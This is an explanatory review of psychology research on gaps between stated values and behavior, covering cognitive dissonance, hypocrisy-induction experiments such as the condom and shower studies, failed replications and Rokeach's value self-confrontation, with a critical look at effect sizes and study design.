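# Can feedback on gaps between stated values and behavior make people act better?

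## What is a gap between values and behavior?

People often act against values that they sincerely hold. For example, someone who cares about honesty may tell a convenient lie, and someone who worries about the climate may fly four times a year. A value-behavior gap is the difference between what a person's stated value calls for and what the person does. A stated value is something the person says matters to them as a guide to how they should live. Philosophers since antiquity have discussed a related problem, akrasia, which means acting against one's own judgment of what is best. Psychologists came to the subject later, and Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, trace research on whether attitudes match behavior back more than ninety years.

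Gap feedback is information that shows a person the difference between their behavior and a value they hold. A candid friend or a bank statement can provide it. Software increasingly can too, because phones and payment cards record behavior without relying on anyone to remember or admit it. An AI system with access to those records, and to the person's own account of what matters, could point out gaps continually. Whether anyone would act better as a result depends on how people respond when they see a gap, and several of the possible responses leave their behavior unchanged.

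### Values, attitudes, intentions and behavior

A parent says that evenings with her children matter more to her than almost anything else, but her phone's log shows three hours of use each evening.

Her value is broader than her attitudes, intentions or behavior. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, differ in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Strictly, "evenings with my children" is an application of a value, probably the one Schwartz calls benevolence, which concerns the welfare of the people one sees often. An attitude is narrower. Conner and Norman define it as an overall evaluation of some object, such as scrolling on the sofa, which she may well enjoy. An intention is an instruction she gives herself. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) separates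 goal intentions ("I intend to be around more") from behavioral intentions ("I intend to leave the phone in the kitchen from six to eight"). Behavior is what she then does, and the log records part of it.

An intention-behavior gap occurs when someone decides to do a particular thing and then doesn't do it. It can occur without a value-behavior gap, and vice versa. If the parent never resolved to do anything about her phone, her conduct falls short of her value but not of any intention. If she resolved to clear her inbox every night after dinner, and does so while the children watch television alone, she carries out her intention but still falls short of her value. Many failed intentions, such as intending to finish a crossword, involve no value that anyone would name.

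The distinction between values and intentions matters because most of the good quantitative evidence concerns intentions. Researchers can match an intention to a measure of behavior quite exactly. *Beyond the cross‐section* (Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues, 2025) endorses an old rule that the two should share the same target, action, context and time. A value specifies none of these, so someone has to work out what it requires in a particular situation. *Psychology and Value* (Steinert, 2023), drawing on the psychologist Gregory Maio, points out that two people who both prize loyalty or honesty can work this out differently.

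Most acts also bear on several values. Schwartz's example is churchgoing, which can serve tradition and security at the expense of pleasure and independence. The parent's three hours on the phone might include a long call to a sick sister. So the log alone can't establish that she has a value-behavior gap. Someone also has to interpret what her value requires, and mistakes are likely in that interpretation.

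(The labels in the literature don't help much here. Environmental researchers use "attitude-behavior gap" and "value-action gap" for the same phenomenon, as *Psychological barriers moderate the attitude-behavior gap for climate change* notes, so one has to check what each study measured.)

### How common the gaps are

*Using Cognitive Dissonance to Encourage Water Conservation* (Dickerson, Thibodeau and colleagues, 1992) describes an example from Bickman's *Environmental Attitudes and Actions* (1972). Bickman interviewed 500 people about responsibility for removing litter, and 94% expressed favorable attitudes toward removing it. Only 2% picked up the litter that the experimenter had deliberately left outside, so at least 92%, or about 460 people, approved of removing litter but left it there.

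This result is easy to overstate. Giving a favorable answer in an interview takes no effort, and it shows little about how important litter is to someone compared with being on time for a bus. Some people may not have noticed the litter. The test also covered only one occasion, so a person who picks up litter one time in ten would most likely have counted as a failure.

Larger bodies of data suggest a smaller gap. Conner and Norman combine results from several hundred studies that measured attitudes or intentions first and behavior later. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, attitudes correlate with later behavior at 0.30 and intentions at 0.42. Yang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, find nearly the same figure for exercise, 0.41, across 92 studies with 47,548 participants. People who intend to do more therefore do more on average, but only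 about 18% of the variation in behavior (0.42 squared) is associated with variation in intention.

Jekauc and colleagues cite an analysis by Rhodes and de Bruijn in which 46% of the people who intended to be physically active failed to follow through. Sheeran and Webb attribute the gap between intentions and behavior mainly to these "inclined abstainers", who mean to act and don't, and much less to people who act without having meant to. The more costly people think an environmental action is, the less their attitudes affect whether they take it.

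Some of what looks like weak will in such data may be people changing their minds. Jekauc and colleagues cite studies that questioned the same people day after day. In one, 71% of the variation in intentions to be active came from day-to-day changes within individuals, and the rest from differences between people. A researcher who asks about intentions in January and measures behavior in June can therefore record a gap even for someone who did roughly what she intended each day. Values should be steadier than intentions, since people treat them as part of who they are.

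### What happens when intentions change

These correlations don't show what would happen if someone's intentions grew stronger. Finding out takes an experiment with a control group, which researchers treat the same as the other participants except for the one thing being tested. Suppose a hundred parents see their phone logs, and their evening phone use falls over the next month. The feedback may have caused the drop, or the start of the school holidays may have. A control group of parents whose phones also keep logs, but who never see them, goes through the same holidays, so the difference between the groups is a fair estimate of the feedback's effect. Assigning parents to the groups at random makes it less likely that the more motivated ones end up mostly in one group.

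To compare experiments that measure different things, researchers convert each result into a standardized effect size. The usual one, written *d*, divides the difference between the two groups' averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals spread around their group's average:

$$d = \frac{\text{average with treatment} - \text{average without}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

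If parents in the control group average 180 minutes a night, parents who see their logs average 150, and the standard deviation is 60, the reduction is 30 minutes, or half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.5). Conner and Norman follow the convention that 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

*Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) used this measure to pool 47 experiments. Each experiment assigned people to groups at random, raised the treated group's intentions relative to a control group's, and then compared the groups' behavior. Intentions rose by *d* = 0.66 and behavior changed by *d* = 0.36. In the made-up example above, 0.36 would be about 22 minutes a night. Later reviews also find that raising intentions changes behavior, but they differ on how much. Conner and Norman report one review of 11 physical-activity experiments in which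 intentions changed by 0.45 and behavior by only 0.15, and another, covering physical activity and healthy eating, in which intentions changed by 0.64 and behavior by 0.41.

Conner and Norman also report that in the 2006 analysis, experiments that changed intentions more also changed behavior more, as one would expect if intentions partly cause behavior. The correlation between the two effects was 0.57. But 15 other experiments that barely changed intentions (*d* = 0.07) still changed behavior by 0.20, so changing intentions can't be the only way to change behavior.

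The 0.36 may be too high for an average campaign. Webb and Sheeran included only experiments that had succeeded in raising intentions, so their figure describes what happens after motivation rises, a more favorable case than the average campaign. Publication bias may also inflate the figure, because researchers and journals are more likely to publish experiments that found an effect than experiments that found none. This bias is worst among small studies, which reach statistical significance only when their estimated effect is large.

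If showing the parent her log works mainly by making her resolve to do better, her behavior in the evenings will probably change much less than her intentions, and a study that measures only intentions will overstate the benefit. Some researchers still rely on such measures. In *Expressing intentions is not climate action*, Dablander, Lange and colleagues (2025) object to the title of an online study of nearly 8,000 people, which said that behavioral interventions "motivate action" on climate change although the study had measured intentions.

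### Why a visible gap is uncomfortable

The main psychological theory of what a visible gap does to people is Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people are thought to feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with their actions. In the article *Cognitive Dissonance*, Festinger starts with the items of information a person has, which can be about behavior, feelings, opinions or the surrounding world. When two items don't fit together psychologically, the person feels pressure to make them fit, and can do so by changing an opinion, changing the behavior, or distorting what they perceive.

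*A General Model of Dissonance Reduction* (Cancino-Montecinos, Björklund and Lindholm, 2020) sets out the theory's premises: conflict between related beliefs is unpleasant, the unpleasantness motivates people to reduce it, and people avoid information that could make it worse. Festinger also proposed a rough way to gauge the discomfort, by weighting the thoughts that clash by their importance and comparing them with the thoughts that fit. For the parent, "I was on my phone for three hours" clashes with "these evenings matter to me", while "some of that was work" and "the children were happy" fit with having been on the phone. She is less uncomfortable if she can find more thoughts that fit, or if the evenings matter less to her.

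Elliot Aronson began revising Festinger's theory in the 1960s. As Dickerson and colleagues explain his version, the theory predicts best when people have acted against their picture of themselves, and most people see themselves as good, moral and competent. The discomfort therefore comes more from the clash between "I am a devoted mother" and "I did what a devoted mother wouldn't do" than from a mismatch between a preference and the minutes spent on it. If someone values her evenings but has never thought of herself as much of a parent, Festinger's version should predict discomfort from such a mismatch, while Aronson's should predict little. Aronson's version also led to hypocrisy induction, a procedure in which people first advocate a standard and then recall their own failures to meet it.

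The discomfort pushes people toward consistency, or toward a self-image they can live with. There are easier ways to achieve both than behaving better, so neither version predicts that the discomfort will improve anyone's conduct.

### What people can do about a visible gap

Suppose that every Sunday the parent's phone now shows her a chart of her evening phone use that week, under a sentence she wrote about wanting to be present for her children.

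The parent can change her behavior. She puts her phone in a kitchen drawer at six, and by the third week the chart shows forty minutes a night. The feedback's designers want this outcome, but it is hard to achieve. Sheeran and Webb note that people forget, miss the moment to act, fall back into automatic habits, or meet a temptation they hadn't planned for. In one experiment they cite, 8% of healthy young participants forgot an intended action after a five-second delay, and 24% did when something else divided their attention. So the parent may fully accept the chart, try to change, and still be at two and a half hours a night by Christmas.

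A defensive response is anything she might do to ease the discomfort of the gap without changing her behavior.

She can lower the value by deciding that children need time to themselves and that quality matters more than hours. Steinert notes that some people adapt their values when they learn that their behavior doesn't match them. Dissonance researchers have studied the equivalent shift in attitudes more than any other response. The change may be self-deception, but she may also have overstated the value at first because of what she thought mothers were supposed to say, and the chart may have helped her notice. It is difficult for her to tell which happened, and harder for anyone else. This difficulty leads to the dispute over whether people's choices or their considered judgments better show what they want.

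Or she can keep the value and excuse the lapse. She might say that she had a bad month at work, that her manager texts at all hours, or that every other parent does the same. Cancino-Montecinos and colleagues find denial of responsibility and rationalization among the responses that experimenters have documented. Sheeran and Webb describe people making such excuses in advance, when what they want to do conflicts with what they feel they should do, and so talking themselves out of their intentions. Here too, some excuses are true. If her manager really does require an answer by nine, the job is at fault, and a chart of her minutes won't show that.

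Finally, she can escape the discomfort by switching off the Sunday report. Sheeran and Webb call this motivated avoidance "the Ostrich Problem" and trace it to people's wish to keep a favorable view of themselves. It appears to be widespread. Few people monitor their household energy use, check their bank balance regularly or keep track of what they eat, even though doing so makes them more likely to reach their goals. If a study of a feedback app counts only the people who kept the app switched on, it leaves out those who avoided the feedback and makes the app look better than it is.

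Festinger said only that which response people use depends on the person and the situation, and Cancino-Montecinos and colleagues conclude that nobody has since produced a general account. One proposal they review is that people use one response at a time, whichever is at hand. If that is right, two parents who see the same chart could respond differently, one going to the kitchen drawer and the other to the settings menu, depending on which was easier to reach on Sunday night.

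## Does making people aware of their own hypocrisy change what they do?

Someone who notices that she isn't living up to a value can feel better by caring less about it. Hypocrisy induction makes that harder by having people advocate the value, usually publicly, as well as recall their lapses. The parent with the phone log might record a short video urging new parents to put their phones away in the evening, then list the nights last month when she didn't. After urging others to do this, she would find it hard to decide that it's unimportant.

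Elliot Aronson and his colleagues developed the procedure around 1990 to get past a limit of older dissonance experiments. In those experiments, people argued for something they didn't believe, and their opinions then moved toward what they had said. Dickerson and colleagues point out that changing opinions doesn't help with a cause like saving water, which everyone already believes in but not everyone practices. Aronson's group kept the advocacy but also had people recall their past behavior, so that it would clash with their words.

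The theory behind the procedure predicts that people will change their behavior only if they both advocate a value and recall times they failed to live up to it. Advocacy alone should do little, because praising something you believe in shouldn't make you uncomfortable. Recalling lapses alone should also do little, because you aren't a hypocrite until you have preached. Testing this takes four groups: one that does both steps, one that only advocates, one that only recalls, and one that does neither. The recall-only group matters most for gap feedback because it comes closest to what an app or a bank statement does, which is to show people their behavior without first asking them to advocate anything.

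### The condom experiments

In 1991 Aronson, Fried and Stone, in *Overcoming denial and increasing the intention to use condoms*, tried the procedure on 80 college students. Every student wrote a speech in favor of using condoms in all sexual encounters. Half delivered the speech to a camera, believing that high school students would watch it as part of an AIDS prevention program, while the other half only rehearsed the arguments. Some students in each half also described occasions when they hadn't used condoms themselves. (They did this before the taping, so the recall came before the public advocacy. Researchers have run the steps in both orders.)

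Compared with the other groups, students who did both steps expressed stronger intentions to use condoms more often than they had in the past. They also showed less denial about their own risk.

This result concerns intentions, which usually change more than behavior does. The measure is also flawed, because the researchers scored improvement as intended condom use minus past use but asked about past use only after the procedure. A student who had just described her lapses could easily report less past condom use than one who hadn't, which would raise her score even if their plans were the same. The groups did report quite different past use, although random assignment should have made them similar.

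Jeff Stone, Aronson and three colleagues published a follow-up in 1994 with 72 students and a better measure, which was whether students bought condoms at a large discount after the session. In the group that did both steps, 83% bought some, compared with between 33% and 50% in the other three groups. With about 18 students per group, the difference between the hypocrisy group and the next highest group was about six people. The study is still the clearest early evidence for the theory, because neither step alone seemed to have much effect, though students who bought condoms may not have used them.

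The effect on condom purchases didn't reappear in a larger study. *Reducing Denial and Sexual Risk Behaviors in College Students* (Eitel and Friend, 1999) randomly assigned 150 sexually active students to one of three groups. Students in the hypocrisy group made what they thought was a video about condoms for high school students, then marked which of 15 situations that get in the way of condom use had happened to them. A second group learned how often typical students took sexual risks and estimated how their own behavior compared. A control group only answered questionnaires. Every student could then buy condoms for ten cents each while alone in the room, with a bowl of change on the table.

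Students in the hypocrisy group said they would use condoms 93% of the time in future, compared with 84% in each of the other groups. But they bought an average of 2.2 condoms, compared with 2.5 in the control group. Eitel and Friend suspect that their results differed from Stone's because Stone's students had fourteen brands to choose from and theirs had one. They may be right, but they proposed this explanation after the fact, and it isn't obvious why a lack of choice would cancel the procedure's effect instead of lowering sales in every group. The hypocrisy group also scored lower on denial than the control group, but the difference is significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for a change in the predicted direction. The usual two-sided test gives a *p*-value of about 0.10.

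### Eighty swimmers

Researchers can't watch whether students use condoms. Dickerson and colleagues chose showers because they could time those.

They ran the experiment at a campus pool in Santa Cruz, California, during a drought. A researcher posing as a member of the campus water conservation office stopped women on their way from the pool to the showers and asked whether they favored saving water. All 80 participants said yes. She then used a chart to assign each woman at random to one of four groups of 20.

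Women in the recall-only group answered a short survey, with questions about whether they always turned the water off while soaping up or sometimes lingered longer than necessary. All admitted to some waste. Women in the advocacy-only group printed their names on a flyer for campus posters, which urged people to take shorter showers and ended "IF I CAN DO IT, SO CAN YOU!" The hypocrisy group did the survey and then the flyer, and the control group did neither.

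A second researcher, who didn't know which group each swimmer was in, waited in the communal shower room with a waterproof stopwatch. She timed how long each swimmer ran the water, stopping the watch whenever the tap was off. She brought shampoo, conditioner and razors to explain her long stay, and kept her own shower running so that she wouldn't set an example of saving water.

| Group (20 women each) | Average shower | Standard deviation | Turned water off while soaping |
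|---|---|---|---|
| Neither step | 301.8 seconds | 142.3 | 7 |
| Recall only | 248.3 seconds | 146.1 | 14 |
| Advocacy only | 241.1 seconds | 104.1 | 14 |
| Both steps | 220.5 seconds | 100.6 | 14 |

The hypocrisy group's showers were 81 seconds shorter than the control group's (*d* = 0.66, between medium and large), the only statistically significant difference in shower length. The experiment is usually read as showing that hypocrisy shortened the showers and neither step alone did. But the 81-second estimate is very rough because each group had 20 women and shower lengths varied so much. The 95% confidence interval (the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well) runs from about 2 seconds to about 160.

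The bigger problem is that the hypocrisy group didn't differ significantly from the recall-only group or the advocacy-only group. Finding a significant difference from the controls in one group but not in another doesn't show that the two groups differ from each other. Here, an 81-second difference from the controls was significant and a 61-second difference wasn't, but the 20 seconds between them could easily be chance.

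According to the theory, the two steps together should do more than the sum of what each does alone, which statisticians call an interaction. The interaction was not significant, and the averages were in the opposite direction from the prediction. Women who only recalled took showers 54 seconds shorter than the control group's, and women who only advocated took showers 61 seconds shorter. If the effects added up, both steps together would save about 114 seconds, but they saved 81. Adding a second step made no difference to turning off the tap.

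Dickerson and colleagues suggest that women in the single-step groups may have felt mildly hypocritical too. The women who only answered the survey had said they favored saving water and then admitted to wasting it. Those who only signed the flyer had told others "so can you", and presumably some knew they weren't saving water themselves. This explanation is plausible, but it means the experiment can't test the theory, which would have fitted just as well if the single-step groups hadn't changed. It is also the more encouraging reading for gap feedback, because it would mean that the survey alone showed women the gap between their values and their behavior, and twice as many women turned off the tap after the survey as in the control group.

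### Whether people need to advocate anything

*Three Decades of Research on Induced Hypocrisy* (Priolo, Pelt and colleagues, 2019) pooled 29 published and nine unpublished studies. Compared with control groups, people who both advocated a behavior and recalled their own transgressions formed stronger intentions and changed their behavior more. The results also fit the idea that recalling transgressions is enough to produce both effects without any advocacy, as the swimmers' results would suggest. That idea fits poorly with the original theory, in which advocacy turns a lapse into hypocrisy.

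Looking for unpublished studies helps reduce publication bias, but researchers can only find the ones they hear about. The search covered work from 1984 to 2016 and left out three studies from master's theses, and null results in such theses may well never be published elsewhere. Much of the evidence is also about what people say they will do. Mauduy, Priolo and colleagues (2022) note in *When combining injunctive and descriptive norms strengthens the hypocrisy effect* that only a minority of hypocrisy experiments measure behavior.

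A later meta-analysis challenged the idea that the advocacy step is unnecessary. It compared 16 studies in which the first step made the standard strongly salient with 19 in which it made the standard only weakly salient. When the first step was strong, the full procedure had a moderate effect compared with both control groups and groups that only recalled their transgressions. When the first step was weak, the effect was small or not significant.

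The two findings are compatible. Recall may do something by itself, and a strong reminder of the standard may add to it, while a weak one adds nothing. But the studies weren't randomly assigned strong or weak first steps, and they also differed in topic, measures and participants, any of which could explain part of the difference. If the finding is right, it matters for how feedback is designed. A sentence that the parent typed months ago and now scrolls past on Sundays is probably a weak first step. Asking her to write down again why the evenings matter to her, just before she sees the chart, would be a stronger one.

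### Discomfort, or falling short of other people's standards

None of these results shows that discomfort causes the change. Dickerson and colleagues admitted that their procedure might have worked just by reminding the women of their attitudes. They recommended a test from other dissonance research, in which some people can blame their discomfort on something else. If discomfort drives the change, those people should change less.

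Carrie Fried and Aronson ran this test with recycling in 1995. Students who had advocated recycling and recalled failing to do it were more willing than others to volunteer for a recycling organization. The effect disappeared when the researchers gave students a reason to blame any unease on the room. This is hard to explain if the procedure works only by reminding students of their attitudes, because students in both versions got the same reminder. But this is one experiment, and Priolo and colleagues found too few studies that measured discomfort to say whether the procedure produces it.

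Mauduy and colleagues favor a different explanation, that people change because they see they have departed from a social norm, meaning either what most people approve of or what most people do. In their experiment with 80 French university students, three groups first saw charts from an invented survey. The charts showed one group that most of their peers disapproved of discriminating against French people of foreign origin, another that most peers didn't discriminate, and the third both. These students then recalled times when they had, for example, avoided a foreign person or been wary of one. A control group went straight to the outcome measures.

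The researchers asked students how long they would spend handing out flyers for an antidiscrimination association. Controls offered an average of 10.5 minutes, students who had seen a chart about approval offered 25.5, those who had seen a chart about behavior offered 30, and those who had seen both offered 45. Students then played an on-screen ball-tossing game with three invented players, one of them Black. Students who had seen both kinds of chart included the Black player sooner than controls did, but the share of their throws that went to that player wasn't significantly higher (32.4%, compared with 29.8% among controls). The procedure clearly increased offers of future help, but it affected how students treated someone less consistently.

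The design can't show that recalling lapses contributed to these results, because no group saw the charts without recalling anything. The charts alone could have produced them, since people often move toward what they believe their peers do. Priolo and colleagues' pooled evidence on recall points the other way, but it comes from different experiments.

*Social Norm Deviation as a Process Underlying the Induced-Hypocrisy Effect* provides better support, reporting five studies with 774 participants in all. People who believed more strongly in the relevant norm responded more to the procedure, and their sense of having deviated from the norm statistically accounted for part of the change. But someone who thinks society expects people to recycle probably also cares about recycling, so it is hard to separate falling short of a norm from falling short of one's own value. Mauduy and Mange narrow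 the idea further in *Subjective Norm Rather Than Social Norm in the Induced-Hypocrisy Paradigm*. They compared the usual social norm with a subjective norm (roughly, what the people who matter to you expect) as ways to encourage 191 middle school students to defend victims of bullying.

If the norm account is right, showing the parent her log will work best when she believes that other parents put their phones away, and it may do little for someone whose values are unusual. On Aronson's account, the effect depends instead on how she sees herself.

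### Being asked, and being reminded

Hypocrisy induction involves asking people many questions, and questions alone can change behavior a little. In 2015, Chantelle Wood and colleagues pooled 116 tests in which researchers asked people whether they intended or expected to do something, then checked whether they did it. Being asked raised the behavior by *d* = 0.24. The effect was larger for easy and socially desirable acts, and larger among students. In Dickerson's study, the act was turning off a tap, which is both easy and desirable, and the participants were users of a campus pool.

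Mere questioning could therefore partly explain why the recall-only group took shorter showers than the controls (*d* = 0.37). With 20 women per group, the study can't distinguish an effect of that size from one of 0.24, or from zero. The comparison is inexact because Wood and colleagues reviewed questions about future behavior, while the swimmers answered questions about their habits. The review also found little support for the idea that questions change behavior by creating dissonance.

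*Using the question-behavior effect to change multiple health behaviors* reports a trial that compared ordinary questions about six health behaviors with a version designed to arouse the discomfort of dissonance. Among nearly 1,300 people, average intentions were 4.75 with the dissonance version and 4.55 with the ordinary one, a difference of about *d* = 0.19 that was much the same for all six behaviors. As the researchers had expected, people who felt more strongly that they ought to give a high answer also gave higher ones (a correlation of 0.22), so part of the increase may come from people giving the answer they thought they should. If intentions carry over into behavior at the rate Webb and Sheeran found, the extra change in behavior would be about *d* = 0.1.

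A better control group would get as much attention and as many questions as the hypocrisy group. *On the Characteristics of the Cognitive Dissonance State* gives an example. Everyone in the experiment wrote an essay in favor of protecting the environment. The hypocrisy group then recalled things they had done in the past month that may have harmed it, and the control group recalled things that may have helped it. Any difference between such groups must come from what people remembered, though remembering good deeds could have effects of its own.

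The other simple explanation is that the procedure reminds people of a moral standard. Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely popularized this idea in 2008 with an experiment in which students wrote down either the Ten Commandments or ten books they had read, then reported how many number puzzles they had solved. Among students who could exaggerate without being caught, those who had tried to recall the Commandments claimed an average of 1.45 fewer solved puzzles than those who had listed books, which suggested that they cheated less.

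In 2018 Bruno Verschuere and a large group of laboratories repeated the experiment with several thousand students. Those who recalled the Commandments claimed to have solved 0.11 *more* puzzles than those who recalled books, a difference well within chance. A moral reminder alone is therefore unlikely to explain the effect of hypocrisy induction. The swimmer study is consistent with this, because its control group had also just said that they favored saving water, and a very large sign in the shower room told everyone to take shorter showers, yet their showers still averaged five minutes. But the failed replication is also a reason for caution about experiments of this kind, since the original result was well known and had a clear theory behind it.

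### When a related dissonance experiment failed to replicate

The most direct challenge to dissonance research came in 2024 and concerned the older procedure, called induced compliance, in which participants write an essay for a position they reject. Some receive instructions that stress their freedom to refuse, while others are simply assigned the essay. According to dissonance theory, people who feel that they chose freely can't blame the experimenter for the essay, so they should feel more discomfort and shift their opinion further toward what they wrote.

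David Vaidis, Willem Sleegers and colleagues tested induced compliance, in which people write an essay against their own views, with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Participants whose instructions stressed free choice ended up with about the same opinions as those given no choice. Both groups ended up closer to the essay's position than people who had written about something neutral. The team concluded that induced compliance may not provide robust evidence for dissonance, which is a narrower claim than saying the theory is false. Stefan Pauer, Roman Linne and Hans-Peter Erb argued that such instructions give people an illusion of choice, which may not be enough to make them feel responsible for the essay. That is a fair point about the theory, but it applies equally to the many older experiments that used similar instructions and reported success.

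Strictly speaking, the result from those 39 laboratories doesn't test whether hypocrisy induction works. In hypocrisy induction, people argue for what they already believe, and researchers look for a change in behavior instead of opinion. The prediction also doesn't depend on comparing free choice with assignment. The laboratories' result doesn't change the shower times measured in the study of swimmers.

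The result does weaken the explanation. Induced compliance was among the main reasons for believing that this sort of discomfort drives people to change, and Aronson's group created hypocrisy induction by modifying that procedure. Writing arguments for a position still moved people toward it, whether or not the instructions stressed that they had a choice, so a simpler explanation may be that they persuaded themselves. Women who signed a flyer about shorter showers might have done the same.

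The early hypocrisy experiments were also very small. If the true effect on behavior is *d* = 0.4, an experiment with 20 people per group would detect it only about one time in four, and a reliable test would need about 100 per group. Significant results from small experiments also tend to overestimate the effect. A convincing test would include all four groups and several hundred people, measure observed behavior, and follow an analysis plan published before data collection.

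### How long the effects last

In most of these experiments, researchers measured the outcome within minutes. Dickerson and colleagues timed one shower per woman. Stone's students bought condoms before going home, and the French students offered their time and played the ball game in the same session.

Both of the original condom studies contacted students again three months later. According to Eitel and Friend, students who had gone through both steps reported slightly more condom use than the others, but the differences weren't significant, and only 11 to 14 people were left in each group. A later replication with 171 students also found no greater drop in risky sex after one month.

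Eitel and Friend's follow-up is the best evidence that the effect can last. They phoned students after two months and scored their sexual risk on a standardized scale, where zero is average. The hypocrisy group's score had fallen from 0.20 to -0.56. The control group's score had risen slightly, from -0.27 to about zero, and the score of the group that learned about its peers had risen from 0.11 to 0.37. A fall of three quarters of a standard deviation over two months would be a remarkably large effect for a single short session.

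There are reasons to discount this result. The analysis covers only 95 of the 150 students, and if those who hadn't changed were more likely to avoid the call, the hypocrisy group would look better than it was. That group also began with the highest scores, and high scores tend to fall somewhat on their own. The results are also self-reports from people who thought they had urged high school students, on camera, to use condoms, though Eitel and Friend found no sign that students who generally like to make a good impression answered differently. The researchers could count only the condoms in the room, and on that measure the procedure had made no difference.

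Dickerson and colleagues cite older research by Michael Pallak and others in which households that publicly committed to saving energy cut their use for six months or more. The longest-lasting change in this line of research may therefore have had little to do with people recalling their own failures.

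## Does confronting people with contradictions in their values have lasting effects?

Most hypocrisy experiments measured their effects the same day. The social psychologist Milton Rokeach followed some of his students for almost two years after a single session of self-confrontation, a method that shows people an apparent contradiction within their own ranking of values, or between their values and their self-image. He reported that they still valued equality more, and did more for civil rights, than students in a control group. The method doesn't require a record of anyone's behavior, because the apparent contradiction is between the person's own beliefs.

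Rokeach thought that people carry such contradictions around for years without noticing them. Unlike Festinger, he held that the conflict is always between how people see themselves and how they perform, and that people change when it leaves them dissatisfied with themselves. His view is close to Aronson's version of dissonance, but Rokeach targeted values, which he believed shape both attitudes and behavior.

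### What the students saw

McLellan (1974), in *Feedback of Information as a Determinant of Value Change*, describes the procedure Rokeach used at Michigan State University. Each student ranked 18 values, including freedom, equality, happiness and wisdom, by personal importance, and then guessed how Michigan State students would rank them on average. The experimenter then showed them the actual average rankings from 298 students, with freedom first and equality eleventh, and said this suggested that students cared much more about their own freedom than about other people's.

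The students compared this table with their own rankings, then said whether they sympathized with the civil rights movement and whether they had taken part in it. A second table grouped the earlier students by their answers to the same question. Those who had joined civil rights demonstrations ranked freedom sixth and equality fifth. Sympathizers who hadn't joined one ranked freedom first and equality eleventh, and those who didn't sympathize ranked freedom second and equality seventeenth. The experimenter suggested that opponents of civil rights were perhaps saying that they wanted freedom for themselves and were indifferent to everyone else's.

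The students then looked at their rankings again and marked whether they were satisfied with where they had put each value. Nobody accused them directly, so a student who had put freedom first and equality fourteenth had to apply the judgment to herself. Students in the control group only ranked the values.

### Nearly two years of follow-up

Rokeach retested the students' values and attitudes after three weeks, three to five months, and 15 to 17 months. McLellan reports that freedom and equality generally rose in the treated group's rankings but not in the control group's. At the two later tests, the treated students' racial attitudes had also become more favorable to equality than the controls' had.

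The study tested behavior with a letter from the NAACP, a leading American civil rights organization, inviting students to join for a dollar. Students received it some months after the session and again about a year later. About a quarter of the 197 treated students joined or wrote back sympathetically, compared with roughly a tenth of the 169 controls, a difference unlikely to be due to chance in groups of this size. After 21 months, treated students at one of the university's small colleges were also about twice as likely as controls to have enrolled in its ethnic relations program.

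The NAACP letter is a better measure than almost any in the hypocrisy literature. It arrived months later, replying took some effort and joining cost money, and students had little reason to connect it with a psychology experiment. About three quarters of the treated students still didn't respond, so the session changed the behavior of a minority at most.

The weak point is the control group, which only ranked 18 values and didn't hear a university researcher explain what was wrong with caring little about equality. The comparison therefore shows that the session as a whole had an effect, but not that noticing a contradiction caused it.

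### The television version

*The Great American Values Test* (1984) describes a 1979 experiment in which Rokeach, Sandra Ball-Rokeach and Joel Grube tried the method on the public. Their half-hour program of the same name aired simultaneously on the local stations of all three national networks in the Tri-Cities area of eastern Washington. Stations in Yakima, another city in the region, didn't show it, so Yakima served as the comparison.

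The presenters told viewers that Americans ranked freedom third and equality twelfth, and asked whether this meant they were more interested in their own freedom than in other people's. They similarly used the low ranking of "a world of beauty" to encourage concern for the environment. A couple of months later, residents received letters asking for donations to causes connected with Black children, women's sports and the environment. People who had watched the whole program without interruption gave several times as much as people who hadn't watched it.

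That comparison probably exaggerates the effect. Viewers chose to watch, and people who will watch a half-hour program about American values without answering the telephone may already be more generous to good causes. Comparing everyone in the Tri-Cities with everyone in Yakima avoids this problem, but it leaves only one area on each side, so any other difference between the two could affect the donations. The program shows that the method can reach people outside a university, but it is much weaker evidence about how large the effect was.

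### Self-dissatisfaction or persuasion?

At the end of Rokeach's session, students said whether they were satisfied with where they had ranked equality and freedom. Those who said they were dissatisfied moved those values more in the following months than satisfied students did. Rokeach took this as evidence that self-dissatisfaction caused the change, but a student who had ranked equality sixteenth had both more reason to be dissatisfied and more room to move it up.

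To see which parts of the session mattered, McLellan randomly assigned 300 students to the full procedure, one of three versions with a part missing, or a control group, and tested their values four weeks later. One version left out the students' ranking of their own values. Another left out the data on their peers, so students had only their own rankings and the experimenter's interpretation of them. The third left out the experimenter's interpretation, so students saw all the data and wrote down what they thought it meant.

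Neither the version without peers' data nor the version without the experimenter's interpretation significantly changed how students ranked freedom or equality. Leaving out the students' own rankings does not seem to have weakened the effect. Rokeach and McLellan had already found in 1972 that students who never ranked their own values during the session changed as much as those who did, and that three months later both groups were also more willing to act in support of equality.

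This is an awkward result for gap feedback. The version without peers' data was the closest to what an app would do, since it set a person's own answers in front of her and told her what was wrong with them, and it had no detectable effect. The data on other people seem to have mattered more than the data on oneself. (With about 60 students per group, though, the version without peers' data may still have had a modest effect.)

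McLellan's explanation is that people don't trust their answers to a task like this. Many find it so hard to rank 18 abstract words that they suspect they did it more or less at random. A student who hears that her ranking is inconsistent can therefore blame the task. If the rankings of people she knows look about right to her, she has less excuse for dismissing her own. Another possibility is that the peers' data worked as a social norm, the explanation Mauduy and colleagues favor for hypocrisy induction. Students can't simply have copied the average, because the average student ranked equality eleventh and the treated students moved it up. They may have copied the demonstrators, whom the experimenter had presented as the people who wanted freedom for everyone.

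McLellan took his results as a sign that mere suggestion or persuasion can't easily produce even the appearance of value change. But in a 1972 experiment, reported in *Value Change, Perceived Instrumentality, and Attitude Change*, Hollen gave students a short written message arguing that a world of beauty deserved a higher place in their rankings of values. The students ranked it higher at once, and those he retested a month later ranked it slightly higher still. They also came to view policies more favorably if they thought those policies would make the world more beautiful. Hollen concluded that ordinary persuasion can change values.

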